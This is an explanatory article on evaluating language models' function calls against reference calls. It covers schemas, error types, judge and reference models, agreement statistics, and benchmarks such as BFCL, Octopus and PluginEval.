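# Evaluating tool-calling models by comparing their function calls with a reference

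## Function calls, reference calls and reference models

Function calling, or tool calling, lets a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, operate other software. When someone types "add two cartons of oat milk to my cart", the model outputs the name of a function and the values to pass to it, rather than a prose reply. A separate program reads this output and changes the cart. Assistants on phones, in cars and in smart homes can work this way, as can companies' AI customer service agents.

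A developer who builds such an assistant needs to know how often its calls are right, but this is hard to measure. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons why the field had lacked a standard test, the first being the difficulty of deciding when a call is valid. BFCL has since become the usual benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), and much later work uses its tasks or rules.

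### From a request to an action

The developer first describes each function to the model in a schema that gives the function's name, purpose, arguments (inputs) and their types, and specifies which arguments are required. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the rest of the process into five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and the schemas. The model returns a call. The application runs its own code with the values in the call, then sends the result to the model, which writes a reply or issues further calls. A single response can contain no call, one call or several.

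According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". A call is text, so an evaluator can check it without running anything. The model receives only the schema and any results, not the code behind the function, so it lacks any details the developer left out. If a navigation function assumes driving and the schema does not mention this, the model has to guess.

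*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) represents a function call as a pair, c = (f, a), where f is a function from the available list and a is the set of values for its arguments. Running c returns an observation o, which the model may use in a later call. Some evaluations compare the model's c with a reference call, while others check only what running c did.

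### A small catalogue

Take a phone assistant with three functions:

```
add_to_cart(item, quantity = 1)
start_navigation(destination, mode = "driving")
set_brightness(level)          # level from 0 to 100
```

The model receives each of them as a schema, usually in a data format named JSON. For the shopping function it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "add_to_cart",
  "description": "Add a product to the user's shopping cart.",
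  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the product"},
      "quantity": {"type": "integer", "default": 1}
    },
    "required": ["item"]
  }
}
```

Correct calls for "add two cartons of oat milk to my cart", "walk me to Central Station" and "set the screen to 40 percent" would then be:

```json
{"name": "add_to_cart", "arguments": {"item": "oat milk", "quantity": 2}}
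{"name": "start_navigation", "arguments": {"destination": "Central Station", "mode": "walking"}}
{"name": "set_brightness", "arguments": {"level": 40}}
```

The brightness function has a real counterpart in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026), which trains a very small model to call fifteen Android functions. One of them, set_brightness, has the same range, but its schema declares the level as text, so a correct call must contain "40" in quotation marks rather than the bare number 40. Whether a call is correct therefore depends on the schema as well as the request.

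Because of defaults, different calls can also have the same effect. For "add oat milk to my cart", the model can write a quantity of 1 or leave the quantity out, and the cart ends up the same. OpenAI's optional strict mode, which forces calls to fit the schema, adds a third way, because the developer must list every argument as required and let optional ones take the value null. Exact match accepts a call only if its name and every argument equal those of a stored call, so it would accept one of the three and reject the others. AST matching splits a call into parts and checks each against a list of acceptable answers, so it can allow for such variants.

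### What to compare a call with

The candidate model is the model under test. The most familiar way to evaluate it is to compare its calls with a reference call, or gold call, which is the call or set of acceptable calls that the evaluator treats as correct. A person can write the reference call. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) built the multilingual test in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* on BFCL partly because BFCL's correct answers come from human annotators.

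Even a human-written reference call depends on its writer's interpretation of the request. Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) describe *Trail*, a system for controlling household devices, and give the example of the request "make it a bit warmer" in a room at 21°C. Their reference call sets the thermostat to 22°C. A small Qwen model set it to 24°C and Trail set it to 26°C, and both count as wrong. 26°C does seem like a lot for "a bit", but 23°C would also fail, even though nothing in the request rules it out.

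Evaluators can use a stronger model's call as the reference when nobody has written one. They can generate such a call cheaply for any request. Agreement with it is limited evidence that a call is correct, because both models can make the same mistake. Disagreement may also be harmless, as when one model writes "oat milk" and the other writes "oat milk, 1 carton".

The evaluator can also ignore the wording of the call and check whether it produces the right state. After the oat milk request, the cart should hold two cartons of oat milk and nothing else new. This state check needs a simulated shop or phone in which the calls can run. Even a perfectly written add_to_cart call does nothing useful if the shop has run out. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of spoken assistants, separates producing a call, dispatching it and establishing what happened afterwards. It also describes a benchmark of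 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks that supplies a target database state.

BFCL mixes these methods. According to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), it compares parsed calls on single-turn tasks, and in longer conversations it checks both the state (such as that of a simulated file system) and the model's responses after every turn.

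### Rival, labeller and judge

People speak of a "reference model" for three quite different jobs, and a result can mislead anyone who mixes them up.

A rival answers the same requests as the candidate, and the evaluator compares their scores. Popescu and colleagues did this for small "looped" models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token (a word or word fragment). As "stronger public reference systems" they used ready-made Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. On BFCL's single-turn tasks, their best looped model, with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 86.4%, and Qwen3-8B scored 93.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as Qwen3-8B, scored only 26.8%. It got zero in every category that needs several calls, which may reflect trouble with the output format as much as poor choices. A model therefore has to be tested on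 the task before it is used as a reference, whatever its size or reputation. The rival's calls are not treated as correct answers in this set-up, since both models' calls are checked against the same reference calls.

A labeller writes the reference calls. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee prompted a more capable model, which they call a strong teacher, to invent about 300 user requests for each function and some 5,000 that need several functions, each with its correct calls. A program then dropped or repaired records that named a nonexistent function, left out a required argument or used the wrong type. They did not run the calls while generating the data. Checks like these cannot catch a labeller that writes a quantity of 3 for "two cartons", so a candidate that answers 2 is marked wrong.

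A judge reads the candidate's call and returns a verdict. The evaluation framework *UniACE* (2026) prompts a model with the reference call and the candidate's call and asks for a score of 0 or 1 with reasons. Chauhan and colleagues asked a judge model a narrower question, whether each text argument was in the right language. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) used a judge for a much broader question, giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high the full record of what an agent did on a simulated device and a list of conditions that the agent had to meet. A judge can err by marking a correct result wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong result correct (a false acceptance).

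One model can do two of these jobs in the same evaluation, and then a single misunderstanding can affect both the label and the verdict. A milder version of the problem arises when the judge and the candidate belong to the same model family. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, the highest scorer was GPT-5.2-pro, which is from the same family as the judge. They report high agreement between the judge's verdicts and those of human annotators on a random sample of scenarios, which is somewhat reassuring.

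### How calls go wrong

The catalogue is enough to show the main errors.

| Error | Request | Faulty call | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless call | "How much is oat milk these days?" | `add_to_cart(item="oat milk")` | No function looks up prices, so there was nothing to call |
| Wrong function | "Get me to the nearest bakery" | `add_to_cart(item="bread")` | The user wanted directions |
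| Missing argument | "Add two cartons of oat milk" | `add_to_cart(quantity=2)` | The call lacks the required item |
| Wrong value | "Add two cartons of oat milk" | `add_to_cart(item="oat milk", quantity=12)` | Twelve cartons |
| Value in the wrong language | "Añade leche de avena al carrito" | `add_to_cart(item="oat milk")` | The shop lists its products in Spanish |
| Valid call, missed intent | "The screen is too bright" (now at 30) | `set_brightness(level=50)` | The screen gets brighter |

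Spurious calls include needless calls and calls to the wrong function. The opposite failure is a missed call, where the model does not call a function that the request needed.

Chauhan and colleagues apply most of these checks in sequence. They first check whether the model made a call when the request needed one, then whether it chose the right function, supplied every required argument, and wrote the text values in the right language. Finally, they check whether the whole call matches the reference. A call that fails one check does not go on to the next, so each failure has one recorded cause.

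Ordinary software can catch some errors by comparing a call with the schema. It can stop a call that lacks an argument or has text in place of a number, but not one that has twelve where the user said two. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used BFCL's own checker to sort the answers of 18 open-weight models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on 750 tasks. The most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, got 91.2% right. Wrong values accounted for 4.1% of its answers, wrong types for 2.8% and missing arguments for 0.3%. Across all 18 models, the share of wrong values ranged from 3.2% to 9.5%.

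In the same figures, the rate of needless calls is under 1% for 15 of the 18 models, but the tasks came from parts of BFCL where every request requires a call. Requests that no available function can serve are a better test. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports results on 240 such requests. Asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas", one model called lawsuit_search, presumably because the name was close enough. That model made 17 needless calls across the 240 requests, and two models trained on other data made 11 and 6.

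Published lists of errors tend to leave out the last two rows of the table. ToolScan, a 2024 scheme summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), has seven types: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, malformed output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. It counts a value in the wrong language, or argument language mismatch, as a wrong value. Which language is wrong depends on the software. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes the reverse of the Spanish shop example. In that case, the software accepts only values in a fixed language, such as English, and a model fails by copying the user's words.

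The checker also has no separate category for a valid call that doesn't match the user's intent. It records a wrong value if the reference call matches that intent, and a success if the reference call doesn't match it either.

### Why everyday requests are a demanding test

The functions for turning up a screen's brightness or ordering milk are simple, but users' requests for them are difficult to handle.

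People often leave details out of their requests. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), a study of household reminders, found that some participants said only "turn off the stove", with no time or condition, and relied on the system to draw out the rest. A transcript of a spoken request also leaves out the speaker's surroundings. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) pairs each spoken request with camera and microphone recordings, because a gesture or the speaker's identity may settle which lamp "that one" is. *Audio2Tool* (2026), a speech benchmark with 152 functions for cars, homes and wearables, includes a level at which one person says "Navigate home" while another, in the background, asks for the temperature to be set to 72.

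Masood and colleagues measured how vaguer requests affect accuracy. They had GPT-5 reword requests from an existing smart-home benchmark, in which nearly every request named the room, the device, the operation and the value. Trail made the right call on 99.4% of the requests in their original wording. That fell to 88.5% when the wording became colloquial but stayed complete, to 81.7% when the user only implied the device, and to 70.3% when the user stated only a goal. A Qwen model trained for the same job fell from 99.8% to 77.1%. The test itself may account for some of the drop, because it kept the original reference calls. If "lower the bedroom air conditioner to 20 degrees" became "make the bedroom cooler", the reference call would still specify 20 degrees, which no model could infer from the new wording.

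Some vague requests have no correct call. In a home with two lamps, three small Qwen models responded to "turn off the light" by switching off the living room lamp. The call was valid, but the reference answer was to refuse.

Users don't state default values, so models leave them out. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's model scored 76.5% under exact match on their own test, but zero on requests to make a phone call, because the reference calls contained a setting for whether to dial directly and the model omitted it. They rescored the same answers with a rule that allows a call to omit any value the phone's software would fill in, and accuracy was 100%. But that rule is lenient. Their schema lists the body of a text message as optional, so a call that sent an empty text to the right number would pass.

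Names vary as well. The same model sometimes dropped the plus sign from a phone number, and it reworded locations when it called Google's map function. In the small catalogue, "Central Station", "the main station" and the station's street address may all give the same starting point for a route. "Oat milk" and "oat drink" may or may not return the same product, depending on the shop's search.

Function calls trigger actions, and a wrong action can be harmful. Masood and colleagues mention an oven left running and a front door unlocked at night; one of the Qwen models answered "good night, secure the front door" with a command to unlock the door followed by one to lock it. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee recommend that a phone ask for confirmation before it places a call, sends a message or email, or opens an app. An accuracy figure does not show how serious an error's effects are, because it counts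 a screen set to 45 instead of 40 and twenty cartons instead of two as one error each.

A function call can also cause harm because of something the user never thought to mention. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wrote 205 scenarios with such unstated requirements, using actions from Apple's Shortcuts app. For example, a user who asks to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may need an exception for emergency contacts. The best of the 16 models they tested met every condition in 48.3% of the scenarios. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, so this figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary phone requests go wrong.

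## Side-by-side comparison with a stronger model

A quick way to evaluate a small tool-calling model is to print its calls next to those of a well-known larger one. Nexa AI, a company that builds models small enough to run on phones, did this in April 2024 for its Octopus models, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the larger model. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the results are outdated, but developers still use the method. One Octopus paper from that month shows ten examples, and another reports a score over a test set.

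### Ten pictures

Octopus v3 has under a billion parameters, accepts text and images, and handles English and Chinese. In *Octopus v3*, Chen and Li (2024) compared the model with two OpenAI models working in sequence. GPT-4V extracted information from a picture, and GPT-4 used that information to write the function call. GPT-4 never received the picture, so it could not use any detail that GPT-4V missed.

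The comparison covers ten functions, including buying a product on Amazon, ordering groceries through Instacart, having a meal delivered by DoorDash and getting care instructions for an animal. Each function has one picture, one English request and one Chinese request. Octopus v3 answers both requests, but there is only one GPT answer per picture, and it fits the English request. That leaves ten pairs of calls to compare, all in English.

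Chen and Li chose the functions themselves, introducing them in the appendix as "10 interesting functions". They did not specify a correct call for any request beforehand. They give no rule for deciding when two calls count as the same, no method for choosing the pictures, and no total score. They still conclude that Octopus v3 "performs comparably" to the two GPT models. The model card for the previous version, Nexa AI's *Octopus V2*, restates this as "function calling accuracy on par with GPT-4V and GPT-4", also without a number. Accuracy is the share of calls that are correct, but the paper does not count correct calls.

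The Instacart example is the easiest to assess. The product is a pineapple, and the model has to identify it and put its name in the right argument. Most people would accept "pineapple" or "fresh pineapple", so a missing reference call does little harm. But a pineapple is hard to confuse with anything else. If both models get it right, a developer still won't know how either would do with two similar cartons of milk.

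The DoorDash function takes an address and a description of the food in the photo. In the Chinese example, the address is 同济大学 (Tongji University). The schema describes the address as text and gives two American street addresses as examples, so it is unclear whether a Chinese address should stay in Chinese characters. An evaluator would need to settle that before reading the model's answer. This example isn't a comparison, because there is no GPT call for the Chinese request.

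Of the ten examples, animal care best shows that models can give matching answers in a side-by-side table because they made the same guess. The function takes the type of animal and the type of care, which must be "feeding", "grooming" or "exercise". The request does not mention grooming, yet every answer in the table, from both Octopus v3 and GPT, gives "grooming". Perhaps something in the photo suggested it. If not, the models guessed when it would have been more sensible to ask the user.

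Some of the resemblance between the models may also come from training. Chen and Li used another language model, which they do not name, to score Octopus v3's answers during training. If it was a GPT model, Octopus v3 may have learned to give the kinds of answers that model scores highly, as well as learning the task.

### A score over a test set

Octopus v2, a text-only model with 2 billion parameters, came out earlier the same month. In *Octopus v2*, Chen and Li (2024) tested it on 20 Android functions, such as sending an email, setting an alarm and adjusting a thermostat. Google's Gemini model wrote the test requests, and people labelled the correct calls. GPT-4 was therefore compared with Octopus v2 but had no part in making the test.

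Chen and Li do not state the size of the test. The last column assumes it is 210, because every score in their chart corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 210.

| Model | What it had to work with | Accuracy | Right out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus-0 | 1,000 training examples per function | 99.524% | 209 |
| Octopus-1 | The same, with a cheaper training method | 99.048% | 208 |
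| Octopus-2 | 500 training examples per function | 99.048% | 208 |
| GPT-4 | Descriptions of all 20 functions | 98.571% | 207 |
| Octopus-3 | 100 training examples per function | 98.095% | 206 |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | The 5 most relevant descriptions | 98.095% | 206 |
| GPT-3.5 | No retrieval step | 97.143% | 204 |
| Llama-7B with retrieval | The 5 most relevant descriptions | 68.095% | 143 |

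The abstract claims that Octopus v2 surpasses GPT-4 in accuracy. On this reading of the scores, its best version got two more requests right than GPT-4, too few to rank the models. GPT-3.5 also gained two requests when a search step picked out the five most relevant function descriptions for it. Changing a baseline's setup therefore affected its score about as much as the reported difference between Octopus v2 and GPT-4.

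The models also did not receive the same information. GPT-4 had to work out from the function descriptions what a correct call would look like. Octopus v2 received no descriptions during the test, but it had already trained on up to 1,000 solvable requests per function, each paired with its call, which Gemini also wrote. Such training can teach conventions that a schema leaves open. For example, the function for fetching news has default values for region, language and number of articles, and a model trained on many sample calls learns whether to write them out. The test is fair for a developer choosing between a trained specialist and an off-the-shelf generalist for these 20 functions, but it doesn't establish that the specialist is better at function calling in general.

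The requests were also unusually complete. Nexa AI notes on the model card that each one includes every parameter its function needs, and that users' requests should do the same. Masood and colleagues found with household commands that accuracy can fall steeply when people leave out details, so 99.5% is probably higher than a phone's owner would experience. The figure also doesn't cover the paper's functions for vehicles, Yelp and DoorDash, for which Chen and Li report similar performance but give no scores.

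The first Octopus model raises a further difficulty, because GPT-4 helped train it and was then compared with it. In *Octopus*, the published version of that work, Chen, Li and Ma (2025) used GPT-4 to write the training requests and answers and then to check them, which removed about 1,000 faulty items. They generated the test requests with the same template as the training requests, and human annotators supplied the correct calls. Half of the requests had no suitable function. GPT-4 scored 96%, and the four Octopus versions scored 92% or 93%. When Chen and colleagues added a filter that blocks any output the schema rules out, such as a misspelled function name, the Octopus versions scored between 94% and 97%, and two of the four scored higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 ran without the filter, because OpenAI's interface does not provide the word-by-word probabilities that the filter needs.

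One of GPT-4's recorded errors was changing the function name "send_emil" to "send_email". This fixed the spelling, but the call would have failed because the function was defined under the misspelled name. The evaluators could count this against GPT-4 because they compared its calls with references written by humans. If they had used GPT-4's own calls as the reference, they would have marked a candidate wrong for copying the name correctly.

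### What agreement measures

Evaluators without reference calls often instead count how many times the candidate model agrees with the reference model. We can use simple arithmetic to relate this count to accuracy.

Assume that each request has exactly one correct call. Let *a* be the probability that the candidate is right and *r* the probability that the reference model is right. The candidate errs on a share 1 − *a* of the requests and the reference model on a share 1 − *r*. At least one of them therefore errs on, at most, (1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*) of the requests. On all the others both are right, so their calls are identical. This gives a lower limit:

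agreement ≥ 1 − (1 − *a*) − (1 − *r*) = *a* + *r* − 1

The upper limit comes from the requests that only one of the two models gets right, where the calls must differ. These make up at least |*a* − *r*| of the total, the gap between the two accuracies. So:

agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *r*|

Suppose the reference model is right 90% of the time, so *r* = 0.90. A perfect candidate (*a* = 1) scores exactly 90%, because both limits equal 0.90. An exact copy of the reference model scores 100%, although one in ten of its calls is wrong. The table shows other possibilities over 100 requests, ten of which the reference model gets wrong.

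| Candidate | Correct calls | Agreement with the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100 | 90 |
| Copies every call | 90 | 100 |
| Errs on the same ten requests, with different wrong calls | 90 | 90 |
| Errs on ten other requests | 90 | 80 |
| Copies the ten errors and adds five of its own | 85 | 95 |

The last candidate is the least accurate of the five but scores higher than the one that makes no errors. Three candidates are equally accurate but score 80, 90 and 100. An evaluator who sees only the scores in the right-hand column cannot rank the five by accuracy.

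When a request has several correct calls, two models can make different calls that are both correct, so agreement can drop below the lower limit. The upper limit still holds if matching calls are either both right or both wrong.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement with the reference model rises with the candidate's accuracy when the two models err independently. *K2P* (2026), which describes a way of improving prompts without labelled answers, works out a simple case in which each question has two possible answers and the reference model gets 20% of the questions wrong, at random. If the candidate's accuracy is *a*, the expected agreement is 0.2 + 0.6*a*, so ten extra points of accuracy add six points of agreement. A perfect candidate reaches only 80% agreement, but better candidates still score higher on average.

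Language models do not err independently, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In the data from HELM, a public collection of test results, each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced the same wrong answer a third of the time. The paper reports that 97.5% of model pairs matched more often than that. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of such cases.

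Part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for every model. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 models' answers with human labels on three datasets about how sentences relate to one another. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 items in the first dataset, 8 in the second and 4 in the third, where independent errors would have produced far fewer than one. According to the study, differences in difficulty could cause such clusters even if the models share no specific flaw. The human label may also be wrong when all 32 models disagree with it.

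Adding more reference models therefore may not help much. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why school students had gone wrong in maths tutoring conversations. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but only from 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the answers two human raters had settled on. The models' consensus answer scored 0.568 against the human answers, lower than the best single model. The human answers were also open to dispute, since the raters, before settling their differences, had agreed with each other less than the models did.

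None of these studies involved function calls, where the overlap may differ. Two models that both get a free-text value wrong can do so in many different ways, but when only three values are permitted, as in the animal care function, they can easily choose the same wrong one.

### When agreement is the right measure

Sometimes a developer wants a new model to do what the old one did, as when a company has a large model that already handles customers' requests acceptably and wants a small one to do the same work for less money. The upper limit is useful here because it also limits how far apart the two models' accuracies can be. If the models agree on 98% of requests, their accuracies differ by at most two points. If the large model's accuracy is 90%, the small one's must be between 88% and 92%, even if nobody has labelled any calls.

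NVIDIA's *Build Efficient AI Agents Through Model Distillation* describes such a replacement. A customer service agent ran on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA generated artificial customer requests, recorded the large model's calls and used them to train and test smaller models. A model with 1 billion parameters reached "98% of the tool-calling accuracy" of the original and needed one graphics processor instead of two. Because the large model's calls served as the only correct answers, this figure mostly measures how closely the small model imitates the large one. If the large model often opened a return when customers only asked about the returns policy, a small model that did the same would have scored well.

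*MENTOR* (2025), a method for teaching small models to use tools as a larger one does, compares how often each model uses each of 12 tools. It uses the similarity in these rates as a diagnostic and bases its main results on task accuracy and exact match. That seems wise, since two models can use a calculator equally often but on entirely different questions.

Agreement is an even better fit for checking copies of one model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies run them for customers. A faulty installation can damage tool calling, so Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares each host's behaviour with that of Moonshot's official service. One version, documented in EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, replays 2,000 stored conversations and computes an F1 score for whether the host called a tool in the same cases as the official service. The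 score falls when the host makes calls that the official service did not make, and when it omits calls that the official service made. The verifier separately checks whether the calls fit their schemas.

Moonshot AI also ran its own service against the stored answers several times and averaged only 76%. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can call a tool on one run and reply in prose on the next. A copy scores 100%, as in the arithmetic above, only if this randomness is switched off or happens not to matter. Moonshot AI set its pass mark at 73% for this reason. In the same results, the host NovitaAI scored 72.22%, about four points below Moonshot AI's own average, and Chutes scored 68.10%. Without the repeat runs, a reader might have taken NovitaAI's score as a sign of a serious fault.

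Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents the company's later tool, which still compares tool-calling decisions and adds tests with known answers, including competition mathematics and questions about images. A host can fail these tests even if it calls tools at the right moments.

### Reviewing the disagreements

People can correct an agreement score by reviewing only the requests on which the models disagree. Suppose a candidate and a reference model answer 1,000 requests and agree on 900. A reviewer reads the other 100 pairs of calls, ideally without knowing which model wrote which, and finds that only the candidate was right in 60, only the reference model in 30, and neither in 10. The models are either both right or both wrong on each of the 900 agreements, so those requests don't affect the difference in their accuracy. The candidate is right on 30 more requests than the reference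 model, a lead of three percentage points.

Side-by-side comparison ranks the candidates correctly in the earlier example, where the reference model is right on 90% of requests. The perfect candidate disagrees with the reference on ten of 100 requests, the reviewer finds it right on all ten, and it scores ten points higher than the reference. The exact copy never disagrees with the reference, so the two score the same. The method also works for requests with several correct calls, because the reviewer can accept both models' calls.

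The review does not measure how accurate either model is, since some of the 900 shared calls may be wrong. Counting them all as correct would put the candidate at 96% and the reference model at 93%. Suppose the reviewer reads a random 100 of the shared calls and finds five wrong. About 855 of the 900 would then be correct, which lowers the estimates to 91.5% and 88.5% but leaves the three-point gap unchanged.

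Developers of medical tests face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* treats agreement separately from sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which a test is right about people with and without a condition. The guidance also gives an example of the problems with discrepant resolution, the practice of rechecking only the cases where the two tests disagree. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, an FDA draft called discrepant resolution alone inadequate for reliably estimating a new test's value against an imperfect standard.

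A reviewer who read only the disagreements would also miss the animal care example from Octopus v3. Both systems' calls contain "grooming", so the reviewer would have no reason to check whether the user had asked for it.

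## Checking whether a function was needed and the right one chosen

If each request has a correct label, an evaluator can check a model's decisions one at a time, starting with whether to call a function at all. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese-language benchmark built around these decisions. It defines a plugin as a service that offers one or more functions.

### Three decisions in order

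Xu and colleagues ask three questions about each pair of a request *q* and a plugin *t*:

- *f*₁(*q*) is 1 if the request needs a tool and 0 if it does not.
- *f*₂(*q*, *t*) is 1 if this plugin can do what the user wants, judging by its description.
- *f*₃(*q*, *t*) is a full set of argument values that fits the schema, or ⊥ if the request does not supply enough information for one.

Each question arises only if the answer to the previous one was yes. For the shopping function in the small catalogue, there are four possible outcomes.

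| Request | Needs a tool? | Does `add_to_cart` fit? | Enough information? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that's everything" | No | | | Reply in words |
| "Walk me to Central Station" | Yes | No | | Leave the cart alone |
| "Put two more in my cart" | Yes | Yes | No | Ask which product |
| "Add two cartons of oat milk" | Yes | Yes | Yes | `add_to_cart(item="oat milk", quantity=2)` |

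The order matters for scoring because a mistake at one step makes the later steps meaningless. If a model responds to "walk me to Central Station" with add_to_cart(item="Central Station"), a scorer that looked only at values would give it credit, because the value matches the user's words. A model that makes no call has no values to get wrong, so counting only value errors favours models that rarely call anything.

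Whether a request needs a tool can depend on the model. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 nano sometimes solved simple maths problems in BFCL correctly without calling the functions provided. BFCL counts these answers as failures because it requires a call. A developer who needs every calculation to go through the company's own software would also want them counted as failures, but most users would not mind the missing call.

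The third decision is also hard to score, because a model can be right to make no call and still give the wrong reply. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* gives the example "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow", which has no destination. The model should ask for one. An evaluator who checks only that the model made no call would also accept "Sorry, I can't book flights", which is false and doesn't help the user. One category of BFCL's longer conversations avoids this problem because the user's first message omits a key detail, and the model has to ask for it before it can finish the task.

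### Counting missed and spurious calls

Evaluators usually divide the test into positive requests, which need at least one call, and negative requests, where the model should hold back. Three measures cover most of what they report:

- The missed-call rate is the share of positive requests on which the model left out a required function.
- The spurious-call rate is the share of negative requests on which the model made a call it should not have made.
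- Name accuracy is the share of requests on which the functions the model called are the ones in the reference call, whatever their arguments.

Calling the wrong function is both a missed call and a spurious one. If the user asks for directions to a bakery and the model adds bread to the cart, start_navigation is missing and add_to_cart is unwanted. Xu and colleagues give each failed request a single cause and count spurious calls only on negative requests, so they would record this as a missed call. Their definition of success also doesn't penalise extra calls on positive requests, which pass if the model makes every required call with correct arguments. A model asked to add oat milk to the cart would pass even if it also turned the screen up to full brightness.

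There are two ways to score negative requests, which test whether a model refrains from calling a function it shouldn't. On a global negative, any call is an error. On a targeted negative, only a call to one designated function is an error, so a model that calls another unsuitable function still passes. Targeted negatives help detect when a particular plugin activates by mistake, but they can make a model look more careful than it is.

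### One function, similar functions and several calls

If only one function is available, the model only has to decide whether to call it, so name accuracy adds little. BFCL's harder single-turn tasks offer several functions, one of which is right, or require several calls, or both.

Choosing from a longer list of functions is not always harder. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system on 300 BFCL tasks, each with lists of six lengths from 2 to 64 functions, adding only functions on distant topics. Accuracy was a third of a percentage point lower with 64 functions than with 2, a difference that could be chance. The system chose wrongly in 29 of the 1,800 decisions and never picked an added function. But on 100 other cases, where it had to decide whether any function applied, it was right only 52 times, about as often as random guessing. Its incorrect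 calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so blocking every call with confidence below 0.7 would not have stopped them all.

Similar functions are a better test, and companies' software also tends to contain them. In *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, Song, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the model every function for a line of business, such as 91 for banking or 100 for telecommunications. The part of BFCL they compare CallNavi with offers fewer than five at a time.

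If the alternatives are too similar to the correct function, one of them may also be able to do the job. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* starts with the 20 functions whose descriptions are closest to the request and has a model rate, from 1 to 5, how plausibly each could answer it. For ordinary single-call requests, it drops every alternative rated 3 or higher. If the small catalogue also had an order_groceries function, "get me some oat milk" would have two reasonable calls, and an evaluator who accepted only add_to_cart would mark a correct order_groceries call wrong.

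When a request needs several calls, a model may get only some of them right. Xu and colleagues give no credit for partial success, which seems right for a user who asked for a flight and a hotel and got only the hotel. The evaluator also has to count the calls to each function. "Add oat milk and bread" needs two calls to add_to_cart, and a check that lists each function name once would not detect that the call for bread was missing.

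An average score over all kinds of request can hide a model's tendency to make the wrong number of calls. The diversity study trained three copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one on its own data and one each on the public datasets ToolACE and APIGen. The ToolACE and APIGen models had almost the same overall score on BFCL's expert-written single-turn tasks, 77.8% and 77.1%. But on the 200 tasks that required both choosing among functions and making several calls, the ToolACE model got 55.0% right and the APIGen model 83.5%. The ToolACE model made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 36% of those 200 tasks.

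The order of the calls should count only when it affects the result. An evaluator should ignore whether the model adds oat milk to the cart before or after starting navigation, for example. Order matters in one of Song and colleagues' hardest questions, where the model must look up a package's ID before it can look up the delivery status. The ID is unknown until the first call runs, so their reference calls contain a placeholder for it, which the scorer skips. Order can also matter when neither call uses the other's result, if both change the same thing. For example, if one call locks a door and another unlocks it, the later call determines whether the door ends up locked.

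A reference sequence may also contain an unnecessary step. In one example from the diversity study, a user wanted a summary of a TikTok video. The draft reference had one call to fetch a version without the watermark and a second to look up the video's details, although the original link was enough for the lookup. A judge model rejected the example. If it had stayed in a test, a candidate model that looked up the details directly would have been marked as missing a call.

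### How PluginEval builds deceptive requests

PluginEval, released in August 2026, has 3,000 Chinese requests for 54 plugins with 63 functions in total. Of the requests, 2,500 need a call and 500 do not.

To produce a reference call, several models each propose one. Software checks each proposal against the schema, and a judge model checks whether the request supports the values. The call then runs on the real service, and another check tests whether the result answers the user. The best proposal becomes the reference if its score is high enough. Otherwise, the models try again with a record of what went wrong. They can also propose making no call, which a judge accepts if the request lacks information or the user asks for something the plugin cannot do. People verified the final set. When Xu and colleagues removed the check on results, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 78%, because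 many calls fitted the schema and ran without errors but returned something irrelevant.

The simplest way to make a negative request, one that no available function can fulfil, is to take a positive one and remove the function it needs. *Hammer* (2024) made 7,500 training examples this way after finding that training small models to choose functions made them worse at detecting when none was suitable. *APIGen* (2024) made 8,000 by removing needed functions or required parameters. This method leaves to chance whether any remaining function is plausible enough for a model to call by mistake.

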